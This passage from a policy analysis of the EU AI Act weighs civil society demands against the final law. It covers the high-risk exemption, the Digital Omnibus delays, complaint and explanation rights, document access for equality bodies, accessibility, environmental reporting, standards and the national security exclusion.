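2. improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
3. detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
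4. performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The provider decides whether its system is exempt. If it decides that it is, it must document its reasons before selling the system, register the system and show the documentation to an authority on request. The deployer's duties, including the FRIA and the notice to affected people, then also no longer apply.

The exemption benefits companies, which would otherwise have to meet the full requirements even for minor tools. The argument for it is that any list of uses is bound to include some harmless software, such as a program that only converts job applications into a standard format. The coalition argued that risk depends on context as well as on a system's category, which supports some exemption of this kind.

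It does not support leaving the decision to the provider, which profits from a low classification and may know little about how customers will use the system. Coalition members wrote in 2024 that intense lobbying by industry had turned classification into "a self-regulatory exercise". *Packed with loopholes* (2024), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and two partner organisations, likewise lists companies' assessment of their own risks among the Act's five main flaws.

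These criticisms give too little weight to the rule that listed systems are always high-risk if they profile people. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. A provider therefore cannot exempt software that ranks job applicants or scores benefit claimants. Authorities can also reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

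The exemption is more worrying for systems that influence decisions without scoring anyone. For example, an AI tool might summarise asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. Its provider could call this a preparatory task, but a summary that omits an account of torture could lead to a wrongful deportation.

The 2024 assessment wrongly claims that providers who use the exemption do not have to register systems they supply to police and migration authorities. Article 49(4) requires them to register these systems, but in the non-public section and without the reasons for the exemption. In the asylum example, outsiders would therefore have no public entry to check.

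### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to 2 August 2028. The amendment does not expressly postpone registration, but no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so registration presumably has to wait as well.

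Lawmakers gave two main reasons in the recitals: the harmonised standards and guidance were late, and many countries had not set up their authorities. These reasons are stronger for providers, who need standards to know how to build and test a system, than for deployers. A city does not need a technical standard to tell claimants that it uses AI or to identify the groups that the system's mistakes might harm, though its fundamental rights impact assessment draws on information from the provider.

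The delay also enlarges an existing gap. The Act generally does not apply to high-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly. A provider that sells one copy before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the requirements. EDRi warns that this encourages companies to release systems before the deadline. Frequent updates may eventually change many of these systems enough to bring them under the rules. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

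Two smaller changes affect transparency and FRIAs:

- **Exempted systems.** The Commission had proposed that providers relying on Article 6(3) should no longer have to register. Parliament and the Council kept registration but shortened the entry. Providers must still state which of the four conditions they rely on, but they no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where the system is available. The lawmakers argued that simpler entries were proportionate for systems without significant risk. The difficulty is that outsiders needed the deleted summary to judge whether the provider had assessed the risk correctly.
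- **FRIAs.** Deployers can now refer to their data protection impact assessment, or copy parts of it, where it already meets a requirement of Article 27. EDRi accepts that this can avoid duplication but fears that deployers will treat the older document as a substitute. The wording does not allow that, since any requirement the older document does not cover still applies. In practice, much will depend on how clearly the AI Office's template separates the two.

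The European Parliament presented the changes as helping companies while keeping the Act's main provisions. Experts and members of Parliament had regretted the delay when the Commission first proposed it (Armangau, 2025, *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*). By July 2026, industry was calling the EU's wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital rights groups said it went too far (Stan, 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*).

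The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the Omnibus from the opposite side to EDRi. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that Brussels mostly "bought (itself) more time" with the amendments, seventeen months by her count. She says a single standard for healthcare, policing and education may be nearly useless for some of them. She also says too few bodies are qualified to assess products under several EU laws at once. She doubts that complex rules protect fundamental rights, since such rules favour companies with enough lawyers and money to handle them.

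EDRi and Raposo agree that the delay does not give companies legal certainty. EDRi would have kept the rules and dates and provided guidance, compliance tools and better-funded authorities, whereas Raposo thinks the rules themselves need redesigning. Her examples are persuasive on technical standards and product checks, but they mostly concern providers, so they give little reason to weaken the comparatively simple duties that the coalition wanted for deployers.

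### Example: welfare claims and job applications

Suppose a city buys software that scores welfare claims to help decide who qualifies, and a private retailer buys software that ranks job applicants. Suppose also that the city's system does not amount to banned social scoring. Annex III lists both uses, and both systems profile people, so neither provider can use the exemption.

| | City | Retailer |
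| --- | --- | --- |
| FRIA | Required; results go to the market surveillance authority | Not required |
| Data protection impact assessment | Almost certainly required; summary is public | Almost certainly required; no duty to publish |
| Check before use | Must confirm that the provider has registered the system | No equivalent duty |
| EU database | Registers its use, with summaries of both assessments | Registers nothing |
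| Notice | Tells claimants that they are subject to the system | Tells applicants that they are subject to the system |
| Start date for a new system | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Start date for a system already on the market by then | 2 August 2030 at the latest | None, unless the design changes significantly |

Under the coalition's proposal, the two columns would have been almost the same. Under the Act, a journalist could use the database to find every city that has registered a particular welfare system and read what each concluded about the risks. The journalist would also find the provider's entry for the hiring software, but no list of employers that use it. Applicants would learn about the software from the retailer's notice, and could ask for an explanation if the software contributed to a decision that seriously affected them.

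## Redress for affected people, and the demands on access, environment, standards and scope

The right to ask for such an explanation did not exist in the 2021 draft, which gave individuals no rights at all. In their statement, the coalition asked for:

- a right not to be subject to AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk or break the Act;
- a right to a clear explanation, in a form accessible to persons with disabilities, of any decision made with the help of an AI system within the Act's scope;
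- an effective remedy, for individuals and for groups, when someone infringes their rights under the Act;
- a way for public interest organisations to complain to the national authority, which would then have to investigate.

Lawmakers adopted a short section on remedies, which includes a right to complain (Article 85) and a right to an explanation (Article 86). They left out the right not to be subject to unlawful AI systems. They reasoned in *Recital 170*, on the European Commission's AI Act website, that EU and national law already provide effective remedies for people harmed by AI systems.

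An applicant rejected because of her ethnic origin can sue the employer for discrimination, whether or not it used software. But she needs some evidence of discrimination, which is hard to find when she cannot see how the software treated other applicants. The high-risk rules will require the software's provider to examine its training data for bias, but the Act does not entitle her to compensation if the provider fails to do so. Whether she can sue over that failure depends on national law.

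### Complaints to an authority

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe someone has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority, even if the AI system involved has never affected them.

The authority must take the complaint "into account" in its work and handle it under its own procedures, but Article 85 does not require it to investigate, reply or reach a decision. EU data protection law is stricter, because it lets complainants take a data protection authority to court if it does not tell them within three months how their case is progressing or how it ended.

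A well-documented complaint can still force an investigation indirectly. Under Article 79, an authority with sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. Article 82 requires authorities to act against a high-risk system that endangers fundamental rights or another public interest, even if it complies with the Act. The coalition wanted complaints to trigger these procedures, but the authority decides whether a complaint gives it enough reason to start.

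Some complaints will go to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as those that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. According to Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, the AI Office may, but need not, use its powers after a complaint. If a national authority asks it to look into a system, it must say within four months whether it will act, but this requirement does not cover complaints from the public.

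#### Can organisations complain?

Article 85 of the Act lets public interest organisations complain to national authorities, because it gives the right to "any natural or legal person" and a registered association is a legal person. In their 2024 assessment, coalition members wrongly wrote that the Act does not allow this. The mistake may come from Parliament's 2023 vote against a specific right for such organisations, which Chander reported.

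The assessment is right that the Act contains no right to representation. An asylum seeker who is afraid to complain about the authority deciding her case has no right under the Act to have an organisation complain on her behalf. She would depend on an organisation choosing to file its own complaint.

Groups can also go to court, which the assessment does not mention. Article 110 adds the AI Act to the laws enforceable under the Representative Actions Directive. This directive lets approved organisations, such as consumer associations, sue a company on behalf of many consumers to stop a practice or obtain compensation. Article 110 has applied since 27 July 2026. If a shopping app used banned manipulation to cause thousands of customers serious financial losses, a consumer association could sue for all of them.

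However, the directive only protects consumers against businesses, so it will rarely help the job applicants, benefit claimants and asylum seekers whose situations prompted many of the coalition's demands.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 entitles a person to an explanation from the deployer if:

1. the deployer made a decision about them on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure;
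2. the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree; and
3. they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. For example, a bank might have to tell a customer that an AI system gave him a low credit score, that an employee refused the loan mainly because of this score, and that his irregular income counted against him. The bank would probably not have to reveal the formula used to calculate the score.

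The right covers decisions that a person makes with the help of AI, which makes it broader in this respect than the comparable right in EU data protection law. That right mainly concerns decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so many organisations can avoid it by having an employee approve the result.

In other respects, Article 86 gives people less than the coalition wanted. It covers only high-risk systems and does not require an accessible format. If a provider has exempted its system from the high-risk rules, the right does not apply, so an asylum seeker could not use it to find out that software had summarised his interview. EU and national law can also restrict the right, for example to protect a police investigation.

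Article 86 sets no deadline for an answer, and it is not on the Act's general list of breaches that lead to fines, so penalties will mostly depend on national law. Coalition members doubted in 2024 that people would get meaningful explanations in practice. A deployer can only explain what it understands, and its understanding of software it bought depends heavily on what the provider has disclosed.

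### Can people use these rights yet?

The Digital Omnibus on AI did not postpone Articles 85 and 86, which have applied since 2 August 2026. People can therefore already complain about banned practices or about a chatbot that does not disclose that it is an AI system.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 is probably useless for now, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet. Article 111 also exempts older systems, including every high-risk system in use today, and the exemption protects deployers as well as providers. This makes it hard to sustain the opposing argument, that lawmakers deliberately left Article 86 in force and that it refers directly to the list in Annex III.

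The same exemption will limit the right after 2027. If a private employer keeps using an older, unchanged program to rank applicants, the people it rejects may never be entitled to an explanation under Article 86.

### Access to documents for fundamental rights bodies

Discrimination tends to become visible when someone compares many cases, but a rejected applicant usually sees only her own. Article 77 helps public bodies that enforce fundamental rights law, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, make such comparisons. They can obtain documents created or kept under the Act when they need them for their work. If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone broke the law, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests of a high-risk system.

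Under the 2024 text, these bodies could demand the documents directly and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. They now have to ask that authority, which must obtain the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary and grant access "without undue delay".

EDRi and its partners argue that this extra step could delay access and weaken independent oversight, especially of police and migration authorities. The concern is reasonable, since a slow or understaffed authority can now hold up an equality body's investigation. But the European Parliament and Council also extended the right beyond the high-risk systems in Annex III and required the authority and the equality body to help each other. Equality bodies also keep any power they have under other laws to demand information directly from companies, so the change will hurt most where they have few investigative powers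 of their own.

Another limit applies when police, immigration or asylum authorities develop software themselves. The technical documentation stays on their premises, and only market surveillance staff with security clearance may see it. An equality body that suspects that the software discriminates would have to rely on those staff to read the documentation.

### Accessibility, the environment and standards

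**Accessibility.** The coalition wanted accessibility requirements for all AI systems, including their instruction manuals. Lawmakers imposed them only on high-risk systems, and they now apply from the same date as the other high-risk rules. Notices under Article 50, such as a chatbot's disclosure that it is an AI system, must also meet any accessibility requirements that apply to them. For everything else, the Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct, which the coalition had called inadequate in 2021. The European Accessibility Act partly fills this gap, because it already covers many consumer services, such as online shops and banking, whether or not they use AI. It does not cover most software that employers use internally, and EDRi was still asking for accessibility requirements for all AI systems in 2025.

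**Environment.** The coalition wanted the public to know what resources each AI system consumes and what emissions it causes, from training to the data centres that run it. The Act instead requires providers of general-purpose models to document energy consumption for regulators. The public has no right to these figures, so a city that wants to buy the less wasteful of two systems has to rely on what the sellers choose to disclose. The Act also calls for technical standards on reducing the resources that high-risk systems use and on developing general-purpose models efficiently, and it encourages voluntary codes on sustainability. In 2024, coalition members called the reporting standards a "crucial first step" but pointed out that the Act does not address water and minerals. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must report on progress with the standards for general-purpose models and consider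 whether binding measures are necessary.

**Standards.** In the statement, the coalition called the European standards organisations "opaque private bodies largely dominated by industry actors". It wanted harmonised standards to cover only technical questions and legislators to decide matters such as bias. The distinction is hard to draw. Suppose a standard allowed hiring software to reject qualified women up to 10% more often than qualified men. Measuring the difference is technical, but choosing the 10% limit means deciding how much discrimination to tolerate.

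Lawmakers refused to separate technical standards from questions of fundamental rights. Under Article 40, a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, which can include those on bias. Article 40 also calls for balanced representation in the writing of standards. This partly meets the coalition's demand to take part, though civil society groups still need the money and expertise to do so. The Commission can write its own specifications if a standard does not sufficiently address fundamental rights, and market surveillance authorities can act against a system even if it follows a standard.

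The coalition worried that private bodies would decide what the high-risk rules mean, but it did not foresee that late standards would help to postpone those rules. The Commission shares the responsibility because, according to the recitals of the Omnibus, its alternatives to standards were also late. The new dates are fixed, so lawmakers would have to amend the Act again to delay the rules further.

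### Scope and resources

The 2021 draft largely exempted the EU's existing large-scale IT systems for migration and policing. These include Eurodac, which stores asylum seekers' fingerprints, and the Schengen Information System, which police and border guards use to search for people and objects. The coalition wanted to delete the exemption. Lawmakers replaced it with a requirement that AI components in service before 2 August 2027 comply by 31 December 2030, and the 2026 amendments kept that deadline. The bans in Article 5 already apply to these systems, but most other safeguards might not apply until more than nine years after the coalition asked for them.

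The coalition wanted the same rules to apply to EU-based providers and deployers when their systems affect people outside the EU. Lawmakers refused this for providers. The Act covers foreign companies whose systems produce output for use in the EU, but it does not stop a European company from selling emotion recognition to schools abroad. This gap is hard to defend when the buyer is a repressive government, even though product safety law usually protects only the home market and other countries can pass their own bans. The EU also already controls exports of some surveillance technology.

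The Act's coverage of deployers reaches further abroad than coalition members suggested in 2024, when they discussed only providers. Article 2 covers deployers established in the EU without saying that the people affected must live there, so a European bank that scores customers in Morocco is arguably subject to the Act. But the customers may have no right to an explanation, because the Act covers only affected persons "located in the Union". People who apply for a European visa from abroad could face the same problem.

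In 2021 the Commission expected each member state to need between 1 and 25 full-time staff to enforce the Act, which the coalition called "clearly insufficient". The Act requires governments to give their authorities adequate resources but sets no minimum. In the Omnibus, lawmakers wrote that the AI Office should have enough permanent expert staff, but again gave no number. The delays in setting up national authorities support the coalition's broader worry about enforcement, but they aren't evidence that governments gave the authorities too few staff.

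Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company operates them. The 2021 statement did not mention national security, probably because the Commission's draft excluded only military systems and the Council presidency had just proposed the wider exclusion.

By 2024 coalition members considered the national security exemption one of the Act's major gaps. They warned that a government could invoke national security to introduce biometric mass surveillance without any of the Act's safeguards, and ECNL called such uses a "rights-free zone". The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so lawmakers had reason to exclude some national security uses. Coalition members argued that governments should have to justify each exception individually, and they believe the Court of Justice's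 case law requires this.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If an intelligence agency lets the police use its face recognition system to investigate burglaries, the Act applies to that use. In its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the European Commission also favours a narrow reading of the exclusions so that they do not undermine the Act's protections, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

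The guidelines do not fully close the national security loophole, because they are not binding and the Act does not require a government to prove that a threat is real before it starts using a system. EDRi wrote in 2025 that the guidelines closed this "dangerous loophole", but in the same article it called for the removal of blanket national security exemptions.
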